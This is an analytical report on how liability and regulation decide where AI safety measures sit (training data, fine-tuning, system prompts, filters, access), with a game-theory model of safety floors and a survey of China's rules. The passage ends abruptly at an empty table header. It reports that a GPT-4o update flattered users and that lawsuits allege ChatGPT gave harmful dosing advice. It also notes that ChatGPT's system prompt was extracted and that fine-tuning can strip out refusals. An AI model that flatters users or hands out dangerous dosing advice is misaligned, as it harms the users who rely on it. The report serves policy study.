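# How Legal Responsibility Shapes Where AI Safety Measures Are Placed

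## The layers where a safety measure can sit, and who controls each

A large language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and writes text in response to requests. Few firms can afford to train a leading model, so most products built on these models depend on a chain of companies. The *model provider* trains a model and releases it. A *downstream developer* adapts another firm's model or builds a product on it. A *deployer* runs or uses the resulting system in a real setting, as a hospital does when it offers patients a chatbot. One company can fill every role, as OpenAI does when it trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT.

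All of these firms can act against harmful answers, but they do so at different *layers*: the training data, the fine-tuning that follows, the standing instructions in the system prompt, the filters around the model, and the rules on who gets access. Governments have begun to regulate the same chain, but they disagree about which firm should be responsible for what. A law that burdens the model provider may lead to different safety work from a law that burdens the hospital, or it may lead to the same work paid for by a different firm. This matters because some layers hold up against a determined user, while others can be removed by changing a setting.

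The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (those that can do many tasks) gives a similar list of example safety mitigations, which *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) reproduces. They include filtering training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse certain requests, monitoring inputs and outputs, and opening access in stages. The list does not include the system prompt by name, although a firm can change it faster than any other layer.

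### One request, five layers

Suppose a user asks a medical chatbot what dose of a sedative would be dangerous. The user may be a person in despair or a nurse checking a limit, and both could type the same words.

The earliest layer is *pretraining filtering*, in which the provider removes unwanted material from the data before the model's first training so that the model never learns the answer. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a case very close to the dose case, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They hid medical words from models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions and lost almost nothing in subjects far from medicine. With the strictest version of the filter, the largest model predicted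 medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

Filtering medicine out of the pretraining data is far too blunt for a medical chatbot, because the product depends on medical knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, filtering seems to work better on broad fields of knowledge than on narrow behaviours, and information about dangerous doses is a narrow target inside a useful field. The method suits subjects that most products can do without, such as the knowledge related to biological weapons that *Deep Ignorance* (2025) set out to remove. It is also the most expensive layer to revise, because a provider that filtered too much or too little has to repeat the pretraining, and leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

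*Safety fine-tuning* changes the model's behaviour but leaves its knowledge in place. After pretraining, the provider trains the model further so that it declines the dose question and perhaps points the user to a poison line. Providers do this often. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes five major updates to its GPT-4o model in roughly a year, each with new training of this kind. A correction requires a training run and a round of tests, which is far less work than starting again. Safety fine-tuning typically fails when a user rewords the request, asks in a language that the training covered poorly, or splits the question into innocent pieces.

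A model may also stop refusing a request after an update. Insurance Journal's *California Suit Claims OpenAI Chatbot Gave Advice That Led to Fatal Overdose* (2026) reports a case brought by the parents of Sam Nelson, who died at 19 after combining drugs and alcohol. According to the suit, ChatGPT at first refused to answer Nelson's questions about drug use, then began giving dosing advice after OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024. OpenAI replied that the version in question is no longer available and that it has kept strengthening its safeguards. No court has tested the parents' account, but the change they allege would not be technically unusual.

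The *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message, usually from whoever builds the product. For the dose question, the instructions might be to give no quantities and to recommend a pharmacist. The system prompt applies in every conversation and takes almost no effort to edit, while replacing the model is slower. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI found that an update had made GPT-4o flatter its users and validate their doubts and anger. It changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, a process that took around 24 hours.

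The same episode shows two weaknesses of this layer. Outsiders can extract the prompt. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, could publish the old and new versions side by side because someone had already got ChatGPT to reveal both. Instructions are also only loosely linked to behaviour. An OpenAI employee first blamed the system prompt for the flattery, but in a longer account a few days later the company attributed it mainly to changes in training. The prompt edit seems to have masked a fault in that deeper layer.

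*Input and output filters* are keyword lists or separate classifier models that check the model's inputs and outputs. A filter could stop the dose question before it reaches the model, or hold back the answer. The firm can tighten a filter without changing the model, though every check uses extra computing power. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates such filters as very effective against accidental harm and misuse, but still vulnerable to some attacks. They also block the nurse's question. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025) describes developers using one kind of classifier at two layers, with a small, fast version on live traffic and a larger, slower one to clean training data. The presence of a classifier therefore does not show which layer a firm has chosen.

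Access controls limit who can get answers from the chatbot. The chatbot might answer dose questions only for verified clinicians, or the firm might close the accounts of people who misuse it. A firm can easily change these rules on its own servers. These controls fail when someone borrows a login or when misuse looks like normal use, and strict enforcement can shut out researchers who test the system for good reasons.

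### Who controls which layer

How a firm releases a model determines who can access each layer. A *hosted model* runs on the firm's own servers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API), which lets other software send it requests. An *open-weight model* has trained parameters, called weights, that anyone can download, run and modify.

| Layer | Model provider runs its own app | Downstream developer uses the provider's API | Anyone downloads the weights |
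|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Provider alone | Provider alone | Provider chooses before release; others can later train missing knowledge back in |
| Safety fine-tuning | Provider alone | Provider; the developer can alter behaviour if the provider sells fine-tuning | Provider before release; anyone can undo it afterwards |
| System prompt | Provider | Developer, within the provider's terms | Whoever runs the model |
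| Input and output filters | Provider | Provider on its own servers; developer can add more in the product | Whoever runs the model, who may use none |
| Access controls | Provider | Provider admits or cuts off the developer; developer admits the users | Provider until release; nobody can recall the copies |

The last column implies an awkward problem for lawmakers, which is that once the weights are out, a provider can influence a model only through what it built in, and further training weakens even that. Filtering the training data holds up better against further training than fixes made later. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, an attacker needed about thirteen times as much medical text to restore the knowledge of their most thoroughly filtered model as to reverse a leading technique that suppresses knowledge after training.

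Controls on the platform around a model can survive fine-tuning that strips out the safeguards inside it, but they only work if the deployer keeps them in place. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rated twenty mechanisms for governing a model while it runs and found commercial technology already in production for fifteen of them. That finding assumes a cooperative deployer and a user of modest skill. A site that sells unrestricted answers will not keep a dose filter, though a hospital that wants one will.

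Knowledge is also split among the parties that control these layers. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a model's maker knows its limits but not its eventual uses. The firms that customise the model are often smaller and less technically able, and the organisation that uses it understands the setting but may not know about faults in the model or its customisation. In the dose case, the hospital knows that some of its patients are at risk of suicide, while the provider knows which rewordings get past the refusal. Reed and colleagues conclude that placing every obligation on one party makes it responsible for things it does not know about or control.

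### Duty, liability and contract

A legislature can make a firm responsible by imposing a regulatory duty, which requires a certain kind of firm to test, document or block something. An authority can penalise a breach even if nobody was harmed. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that American healthcare groups are lobbying the Food and Drug Administration to place such a duty on technology companies. The groups want these companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

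Liability applies after harm has occurred, when a court decides who pays. In most US states, it falls on the healthcare side when a clinician uses an AI tool, according to Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, quoted in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026). A hospital facing this liability can decline to buy a chatbot built on an API, or it can add filters, ask for a stricter system prompt, or limit which patients use it, but it cannot retrain the model. Anderson says health systems are "deeply concerned" about autonomous AI in high-risk uses. The American Medical Association (AMA), which represents doctors, argues that accountability should follow whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent the harm, which for many faults would mean the model provider.

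Even when a provider runs its own app, liability doesn't determine which layer it must change. The Nelson suit alleges that OpenAI is responsible for a flawed design and a failure to warn, and seeks a court-ordered pause in the rollout of ChatGPT Health, a service that gives personalised health advice. OpenAI could address the design claim with new fine-tuning or an output filter, and the warning claim with a few lines of text. A pause would restrict access to the service. The suit also cites a California law that bars AI companies from arguing in their defence that the chatbot caused the harm autonomously, but that law doesn't specify which layer a company should change.

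Firms can then transfer a duty or liability by contract. In an indemnity clause, for example, one company promises to cover another's losses. Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the AMA's proposed framework for clinical AI targets such clauses in vendors' contracts. An indemnity changes who pays for the losses but not who controls the model. Other terms move the safety measure itself, as when a provider requires its customers to keep a filter switched on.

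*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) accepts private bargains of this kind as long as some identifiable party bears each obligation. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act in some cases anticipates a written agreement between suppliers and the firms that build on their models, which normally have no control over the training data. The division of work depends a good deal on bargaining power. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) warned that small businesses selling AI services may lack the power, access or capability to deal with every risk. A statute may therefore assign an obligation to one firm while a contract leaves another to do the work, and economists have begun to model formally how firms divide that work.

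### What the law regulates, and when someone checks

A law specifies both who is responsible and what they are responsible for, which may be the model's weights, the service or a particular output. The EU AI Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" when its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so in that case the responsibility is for the trained model. EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a proposal that would specify both by classifying chatbots as products and making the firms that provide them strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of fault.

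Lawyers can base different legal claims on very similar conversations. The Nelson suit alleges a defective product. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* describes another suit against OpenAI by bereaved parents, who say that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine without a licence when it drew up a schedule for reducing their daughter's anti-seizure drug. A firm that fears product claims has reason to make its dosing answers safer, while one that fears claims of unlicensed practice has reason to stop giving individual advice altogether or to reserve it for clinicians.

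Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, think that the general-purpose model is a poor object to regulate. Its uses have little in common beyond technical properties such as size and training compute, so rules aimed at the model rely on those properties, which are a poor guide to any given harm. A compute threshold, for instance, cannot distinguish a chatbot that tells users lethal doses from one that writes children's stories. Wang and colleagues would regulate uses and impacts instead. But the firms closest to the use often cannot access the model's weights. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that firms building systems on a large model depend on assurances from upstream about how it behaves. Regulating the use therefore makes the rule more precise, but may apply it to a firm with fewer means of preventing the harm.

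The layer where a provider puts a safety measure also depends on what is tested and when. An inspector might question the bare model before release, send prompts to the finished app, watch the service as it runs, or look only at the answer that preceded an injury. Two laws that both bind the model provider could therefore lead to measures at different layers. If one requires testing the model with its filters removed, the provider has to work on the training data or the fine-tuning. If the other requires testing the live app with a fixed list of dose questions, a keyword list might be enough to pass. Tests before release can also miss a problem. OpenAI's evaluations of the flattering GPT-4o update generally looked good, and the fault became clear to the company only after two days of public use.

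### What would show that the law moved a measure

If a chatbot starts refusing questions about doses in the month a new rule takes effect, the rule may be the reason, but other explanations are possible. The firm may have had no other technical option, since a provider cannot run a filter on a computer it doesn't control. Changing the system prompt is also cheaper than retraining, whatever the law. A firm may act within days to protect its reputation, and OpenAI mentioned no legal duty in its account of the flattery episode. Customers can also press for changes, as when a hospital refuses to buy a chatbot that discusses overdoses.

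Comparing the same model under different legal duties can help show where safety measures are added. If two firms in different countries start from identical weights and their models give different answers, the difference must come from something added afterwards, such as a prompt, a filter or further fine-tuning. The law may not be the cause, because the firms may also differ in their customers and in how much they fear bad press. The evidence for the law's effect is stronger when a single company runs the model in both countries and the model behaves differently in each.

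Comparing one firm before and after a rule holds its customers and reputation roughly steady. The rule's effect is still hard to isolate, because models change every few months for unrelated reasons, firms often prepare for a law before it applies, and legislators tend to act after a scandal that would have pushed the firm to change anyway. Reputation alone does not easily explain a change that arrives on the legal deadline, only where the law applies, and on exactly the point that the rule names. The firm's own explanation helps somewhat, though it may blame the law for an unpopular restriction and take credit for a popular one.

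One can also hold the law constant and compare hosted with open-weight models. If both providers owe the same duty, and the hosted provider relies on filters while the open-weight provider cleans its training data, then how the model is released explains the difference better than who is legally responsible. If the open-weight provider does nothing comparable, the duty may have required something the provider could not deliver.

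In every comparison, it is worth asking whether a firm moved a measure to another layer, did more at the layer it already used, or documented work it was already doing. Only the first is a change in placement, and it is also the hardest to see from outside, because developers differ widely in how much they disclose about their safeguards. In early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still judged it too soon to assess in detail how the new laws in the EU, South Korea and California would affect how firms manage risk.

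## A formal model of regulating one firm in the chain

If a law makes only the hospital responsible for a medical chatbot's answers about doses, the company that trained the model may do less safety work. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in July 2026) models this possibility as a game between a regulator and two firms. In the game, some weak rules lower safety and others change nothing. The harmful rules apply mainly to the downstream firm, which is the hospital in this example. The headline of Yildirim's (2026) report for a general audience, *Weak AI Regulation Is Worse Than No Regulation, Researchers Claim*, therefore overstates the result.

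### How the game works

The regulator moves first and announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for one firm or both. The model provider, which the paper calls the generalist, then brings its model to a safety level β₀. The downstream developer, which the paper calls the specialist, takes the model and brings the finished product to a safety level β₁, which cannot be lower than β₀. The two firms share the revenue.

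A floor on the provider, θ_G, applies to the model it hands over. A floor on the developer, θ_D, applies to the finished product, so the developer has to fill whatever gap the provider leaves. In the simplest version, safety is the only thing the firms invest in, and their payoffs are:

Provider's payoff = δrβ₁ − c₀β₀²

Developer's payoff = (1 − δ)rβ₁ − c₁(β₁ − β₀)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is the provider's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each firm. Because the investments are squared, each further unit of safety costs more than the last. If either firm withdraws, both get nothing.

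Solving the model backwards starts with the developer, which moves last. The developer adds safety until the next unit would cost as much as its share of the extra revenue, which happens after it has added (1 − δ)r/2c₁. If the product is still below the floor, the developer raises it to the floor. Its best response is therefore the larger of θ_D and β₀ + (1 − δ)r/2c₁. It instead withdraws if complying would cost more than it earns, which happens when β₀ is below θ_D − √((1 − δ)rθ_D/c₁).

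The provider can predict all of this. It can invest δr/2c₀, the amount it would choose with no rules, or the smallest amount that meets its own floor and keeps the developer from withdrawing. It picks the more profitable option, and withdraws if neither lets both firms at least break even.

### A floor that lowers safety

Suppose c₀, c₁ and r all equal 1 and a fixed contract splits the revenue equally. With no rule, the provider invests 0.25 and the developer adds 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.5. Each firm receives 0.25 in revenue and spends 0.25² = 0.0625, which leaves it with 0.1875.

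If the regulator sets a floor of 0.49 for the developer alone, the product becomes less safe, even though it already exceeded that level. If the provider invests nothing, the developer must build all 0.49 itself, and it will, because its revenue of 0.245 just covers its cost of 0.2401. The provider then collects 0.245 without spending anything, which is more than the 0.1875 it earned before. It therefore invests nothing, and safety falls to 0.49.

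Safety falls very slightly, but all of the work moves from one firm to the other. The developer's profit drops from 0.1875 to 0.0049.

Some other floors reduce safety more. The provider gains from free-riding when half the floor is more than 0.1875, so when the floor is above 0.375. At lower floors it keeps investing 0.25, and the rule has no effect. Between 0.375 and 0.5, the product's safety ends up exactly at the floor. A floor just above 0.375 is therefore the worst choice, since it cuts safety by about a quarter.

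A floor at or above 0.5 cannot backfire, because any product that meets it is at least as safe as the unregulated one, and no product below it can reach the market. If the floor is too high, the firms may build nothing, but the paper treats that outcome separately from backfiring.

A provider that takes a larger share of the revenue also starts to free-ride at a lower floor. With the same costs, a provider that takes a fifth of the revenue free-rides only on floors above 0.45, while one that takes four-fifths does so on floors above about 0.30. A provider with a strong bargaining position is therefore more likely to leave safety work to its customers.

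Laufer and colleagues prove that the effect does not depend on these particular numbers. In the safety-only game with squared costs, some floor below the unregulated level backfires for every fixed split that gives both firms a share. Laufer and colleagues extended the proof in a June 2025 revision to firms that invest in performance (α) as well as safety (β). The result then holds if, for each firm,

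c_αβ < min(√(c_αα c_ββ), c_αα r_β/r_α, c_ββ r_α/r_β).

The terms c_αα and c_ββ are the costs of improving each attribute alone, r_α and r_β are the revenues each brings in, and c_αβ measures how much work on one raises the cost of the other. Work on safety and work on performance must not raise each other's costs so much that firms would give up on one of them. If the market rewarded only performance, the unregulated safety level would be zero and no rule could lower it.

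The example's result depends heavily on the assumption of a fixed contract. In the paper's own treatment of the 0.49 floor, the firms negotiate the revenue split after they learn of the rule and choose the split that gives them the most in total. The provider then takes about 88 per cent of the revenue and invests 0.245, almost as much as it did before. Safety still ends at 0.49 and the developer still loses its profit, but hardly any of the safety work shifts to the developer. A downstream duty may therefore change the price of a model more than it changes who makes the product safe, at least where firms can renegotiate.

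### Floors on both firms

Even without a regulator, the two firms invest less in safety than would maximize their combined earnings, because each pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue that work creates. In this example, a single company doing both jobs would invest 0.5 at each stage, reach a safety level of 1 and earn 0.5, while the separate firms earn 0.375 between them.

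The two firms could promise each other to do more, but the developer moves last and would profit from breaking its promise. The provider knows this and holds back as well. Floors can make the promise enforceable, acting as what economists call a commitment device. If the regulator requires 0.5 from the provider and 1 from the finished product, each firm gets 0.5 in revenue and spends 0.25. Safety doubles, and each firm's payoff rises from 0.1875 to 0.25.

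Applying the same best responses to other combinations of floors gives these results:

| Floor on provider | Floor on developer | Provider's level | Final safety | Provider's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| None | 1 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
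| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict floor on the developer alone produces a product just as safe as the pair of floors. The provider invests about 0.29, just enough to keep the developer from withdrawing, and takes all the profit. In this simple example, then, the case for binding both firms depends on what they earn and how efficiently they share the work, rather than on safety. The provider would prefer a strict rule on its customers, which earns it 0.41, to a shared one, which earns it 0.25.

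Setting a minimum investment for both firms does not protect safety if the provider's minimum is too low. With minimums of 0.1 for the provider and 0.45 for the developer, the provider cuts its investment to 0.1 and safety falls from 0.5 to 0.45. Raising the provider's minimum to 0.2 makes cutting back unprofitable, and safety returns to 0.5. That minimum is below the 0.25 the provider would invest voluntarily, so even a fairly undemanding duty on the provider can stop the free-riding.

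The benefit to both firms also holds generally. For any fixed split that gives both firms a share, floors slightly above what each would have reached alone leave both better off. When the game includes performance, the proof needs a stricter condition, because firms may gain nothing from the extra requirement if safety and performance already strongly support each other.

### How well the game fits real products

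Laufer stresses in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model is "not a measure of any existing law". The model also does not show whether policymakers should use audits, taxes or liability. Its safety floors most resemble a regulatory duty. By contrast, the cost of a lawsuit like those bereaved families have brought against OpenAI is uncertain, so a firm facing one does not know exactly how much safety is enough.

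A regulator would also struggle to tell whether a floor was weak, because the harmful range depends on how safe the product would have been without the rule. Nobody can observe that once the rule is in force, and safety in practice has no agreed unit of measurement.

The more serious problem for the question of layers is that the game represents safety as a single number, so a unit from the provider's training data is interchangeable with a unit from the developer's output filter. Real safety work is harder to swap. In Laufer's example of software that summarises doctors' notes, the model provider makes decisions about training, general evaluation and safeguards, while the software company handles clinical validation and error monitoring, and neither can easily do the other's part. If a developer cannot replace some of the provider's work at a reasonable price, the provider cannot drop that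 work without losing its customer. Free-riding should then be limited to work the customer can do itself.

The game also doesn't allow a developer to make a model less safe, because β₁ cannot be lower than β₀. Laufer and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning for performance can degrade safety, especially when the weights are open. This is a large omission whenever a customer removes refusals that the provider trained in.

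The model assumes that every firm either meets its floor or leaves the market. If a developer could pass an inspection with a short keyword list, the provider might still cut back on safety as it does in the model, and the finished product could fall below the legal minimum. Even a strict floor could then leave the product less safe than before, so the guarantee against backfiring depends on how well the inspection measures safety.

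The formal results cover one provider and one developer. Real providers sell the same model to many customers. Laufer and colleagues illustrate this with a provider that serves three domains, where a common safety floor for developers lowered safety in two. The revised paper leaves open what happens when several developers or several providers compete. Competition could deter a provider from cutting back on safety, because its customers could buy a safer model elsewhere. A provider with customers in many countries would also have less reason to weaken a shared model in response to one country's rule.

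### The party that can prevent harm most cheaply

An older principle from the economics of law suggests a different way to choose whom to regulate. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the party that could have avoided an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. That party is best placed to compare the cost of prevention with the cost of the harm. The economist Steven Shavell later built formal models of liability, including for accidents that both sides can help prevent.

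*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a primer for policymakers, applies similar reasoning to AI. It advises policymakers to identify the harm and the actor best positioned to prevent it as precisely as they can. Laufer thinks debates about which single actor is best positioned miss the point, because a duty on one firm changes what other firms do.

The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because the worked example has no single cheapest party. Each additional unit costs more than the last, so reaching 0.49 costs 0.24 if one firm does everything and 0.12 if the two share the work equally. An example in which neither firm has a cost advantage will favour shared duties.

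Changing the costs shows what happens when one firm has an advantage. If safety is ten times as expensive for the provider (c₀ = 10), the provider invests only 0.025 without a rule and the product's safety level reaches 0.275. A floor on the developer then reduces safety only if it is set between 0.2625 and 0.275, and by no more than about 5 per cent. If safety is four times as expensive for the developer (c₁ = 4), the unregulated level is 0.3125. Floors on the developer then start to reduce safety at about 0.19, and the worst of them cut it by nearly 40 per cent. These results support a version of Calabresi's principle, since a duty on one firm does little damage when that firm is much better placed than the other to prevent the harm, and far more when it is worse placed.

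The principle is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a formula. The provider can probably prevent some harms at lower cost and the hospital others, so a law that has to make one firm responsible for all of them will assign some to the wrong firm.

### Whether a model can be safe by itself

In their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor challenged the more basic assumption that safety is a property of the model itself. A model that drafts a persuasive email cannot distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, because the harmful part may be a link that the sender adds later. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where more of the context is visible.

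If they are right, β₀ is hard to define. Training a model to refuse questions about drug doses makes a public chatbot safer but a nurse's reference tool worse, so the same training could count as a positive investment for one product and a negative one for another. A regulator setting a floor for the bare model would have to decide which product to base it on. Wang and colleagues are skeptical of rules aimed at general-purpose models for a related reason.

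The objection is weaker for knowledge that very few legitimate products need, such as how to make a biological weapon. Context rarely changes whether a model should share such knowledge, and a defence outside the model does not stop someone who runs the weights without it. Moving the defences outside the model also does not end free-riding, because the developer still needs the provider to test the model and disclose its faults. A provider with no duty to do so may leave its customers to find the faults themselves.

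### Regulating the firms that modify models

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) covers the behaviour that the game excludes. It is about anyone who modifies another firm's model, by fine-tuning it or connecting it to other software, and not about firms that use a model unchanged. A modification can raise the risk by removing safeguards or making the model more capable, even if the person making it intends neither.

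The argument for regulating these developers directly is that they can otherwise undo the safety measures the law requires of the provider. For example, a provider might train its model to refuse to give advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a developer might then override that training. The provider cannot foresee every modification, and a regulator with powers over only the provider could do little about a dangerous one.

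However, downstream developers range from individuals to large corporations, are spread across the world, and are growing in number. One set of rules is unlikely to suit them all, and regulation tends to burden small firms most. Many also lack the access or information they would need to find the risks their changes create, so placing a duty on them could produce paperwork without making AI much safer.

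Williams and colleagues discuss two alternatives. A law could require the provider to limit what its customers may change, which keeps the number of regulated firms small but may encourage the provider to forbid useful modifications. Governments could also clarify how existing liability law applies, or publish voluntary guidance, though this may not be enough for serious risks. They recommend that governments publish guidance for both kinds of firm, include the risks of modification in any rules for providers, and add duties for downstream developers only where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Such duties need a cut-off, and the EU bases its cut-off on the computing power used for the modification.

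This order of priorities fits the game fairly well. Laufer and colleagues find that a floor on the provider alone never backfires, so beginning upstream carries less risk of reducing safety than beginning downstream. However, the game assumes that upstream safeguards always survive modification, so it is not evidence that they will. Williams and colleagues treat the danger that safeguards will not survive more realistically, and that danger is a good reason to keep downstream duties available.

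### What to look for in actual laws

Where a law binds only the deployer or the downstream developer, and requires less safety work than firms already do, the provider can be expected to do less of that work. One sign would be a new version of a model that refuses fewer requests or comes with less detailed documentation, while the provider's customers add more filters. The shift should be clearest when long-term contracts fix the price, since firms that can renegotiate can adjust the payment instead of moving the work.

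A demanding rule on the same firms should instead give the provider a reason to help them comply, perhaps by supplying filters or test results, because it loses its revenue if these customers withdraw. The provider only needs to help enough to keep them in business. Margins should shrink for small developers, some of whom may leave the regulated market.

When one company both trains the AI model and runs the product, no other firm can take over the safety work, so the game gives no reason to expect regulation to backfire. If such a company reduced its safeguards after a new law, the cause would have to be something outside the game.

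A provider that gives away its weights may earn nothing from the products that others build. If δ is zero, the provider gains no revenue from safety and would invest nothing in it even without a law, so a duty on its customers cannot reduce its investment. Any safety work it does must come from a duty on the provider itself, its reputation, or motives that the game leaves out.

Duties on both firms should increase safety work at both stages, and the firms may even welcome these duties. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this could help explain why AI companies sometimes call for regulation. But such calls are weak evidence for the theory, because a large company may also favour rules that its smaller rivals cannot afford.

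These predictions do not specify a layer, but the difference between replaceable and irreplaceable work suggests one. A provider that wants to save money at its customers' expense would probably cut input and output filters first, because customers can buy or build their own, and keep the safety fine-tuning that customers expect in the model. Pretraining filtering is harder to predict. Customers cannot easily replace it, which gives the provider a reason to keep it, but they also cannot easily tell when the provider has dropped it.

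## China's safety standard for generative AI services

China places its main duties on the firm that offers generative AI to the public, whether or not that firm trained the model. In the two-firm game, a weak rule on the downstream firm can lead the model provider to do less safety work. The Chinese rules make that harder because the national standard behind them covers the training data and sets a pass mark for the model's unfiltered output.

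### Who has to comply

The main rules are in the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), in force since 15 August 2023. They apply to "service providers", meaning anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in mainland China. The service provider is usually the deployer, but a model provider that offers its model through an API also counts. A firm that sells API access to only a few businesses could argue that it does not serve the public, and the Measures do not settle this question.

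Organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the mainland public are exempt, such as a university that trains a model for research or a hospital that runs one for its own staff. The article on scope in the April 2023 draft mentioned both developing and using AI products. The final version dropped the word for development, according to the law firm Han Kun's comparison of the two texts, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023).

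The duties fall on whoever offers the service, but they cover several layers of the system. The provider must use training data and base models from lawful sources. If it discovers illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the fault through measures such as further training, and report the content to the authorities. A hospital that rents a model through an API therefore depends on its supplier to meet some of its legal duties.

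The penalties mostly come from existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. Where those laws are silent, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend the service. They can also block services from abroad or take other technical measures against them.

### Filing a model and registering an app

A service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must undergo a security assessment and file with the authorities. The Measures do not define the phrase. The service's provider applies to the provincial internet office, which forwards the application to the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national regulator. An app that directly calls a model already on file only needs to register, according to Guangzhou's guidance for companies, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*. Local offices handle these registrations.

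The CAC (国家网信办) reported 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps or functions as of 31 October 2026 in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 748 and 435 for the end of 2025. Registrations more than doubled in those ten months, while filings grew by two-thirds. Each app must display the name of the model it uses and the filing or registration number.

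Registration presumably relies on the assessment the underlying model has already passed. If so, one full examination can serve many apps, and a model provider that wants Chinese app developers as customers has a commercial reason to file. The CAC's wording does not make clear whether a firm that fine-tunes its own copy of a filed model can still use the lighter registration route. This matters because fine-tuning can remove the refusals the examination tested.

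Filing can also influence which model a product uses. In July 2026 the CAC listed Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, among seven newly filed services that run on phones (Ifeng Tech 凤凰网科技, *7款手机端侧大模型备案通过，苹果智能在列*, 2026). By October, Alibaba's models had been cleared for use in the Chinese version (Tate, *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China*, 2026). The features had still not reached mainland China, nearly two years after their launch elsewhere. Apple's decision to turn to a local supplier's model in one country is good evidence of the law's influence, although Apple may also have had commercial reasons to choose a Chinese partner.

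App stores enforce part of this system. On 31 July 2023, two weeks before the Measures took effect, a leading app store operator announced the removal of nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services, according to Xie and Zhao's *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023). The operator cited earlier rules on synthetic media and told developers they lacked the necessary licence. In November 2026 Apple added a page where developers can submit compliance declarations for generative AI apps distributed in mainland China, according to TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026). The company that applies these access controls may have no part in training the model or running the chatbot.

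### Rules added since 2023

The Interim Measures remain the basis for filing, but regulators have added other rules. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) describes the system as it stood in April 2026. Since September 2025, firms have had to label AI-generated content visibly and in the file's metadata. Platforms must check for these labels before they list an app.

Measures on human-like interaction took effect in July 2026. They cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction, such as AI companions, but not ordinary customer service bots or work assistants. Firms may not offer minors virtual intimate relationships. If a user clearly expresses an intention to kill or harm themselves, the firm must offer help and promptly reach a guardian or emergency contact. The firm must also submit a safety assessment when it launches such a service, and again when the service reaches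 a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

Trial measures on ethics review, in force since March 2026, apply earlier, at the research and development stage. They cover universities, research institutes, medical institutions and companies that do AI research and development in China, whether or not they offer anything to the public. Some high-risk projects, including work on models capable of guiding public attitudes, need a second review by experts. A project can skip that second review if its filing under the other rules already included an ethics review.

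China has no general AI law yet. The law firm Merits & Tree (植德律师事务所) reports in *人工智能月刊* (2026) that in July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, called for faster work on such a law.

### What the standard requires at each layer

*Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) specifies how a firm should show that its model is safe, which the Interim Measures do not. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued it as national standard GB/T 45654-2025, and it took effect on 1 November 2025.

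The standard lists 31 risks. Eight come under "socialist core values" and include inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image and promoting pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five concern commercial wrongs such as copyright infringement, and seven concern harm to other people's rights or health. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

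"Safety" here has a partly political meaning. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that a draft companion standard on training data included censoring criticism of Communist Party rule in its definition of safety. CSET translated the draft's title as *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*.

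| Layer | Requirement in the main text | Suggested test in the appendix |
|---|---|---|
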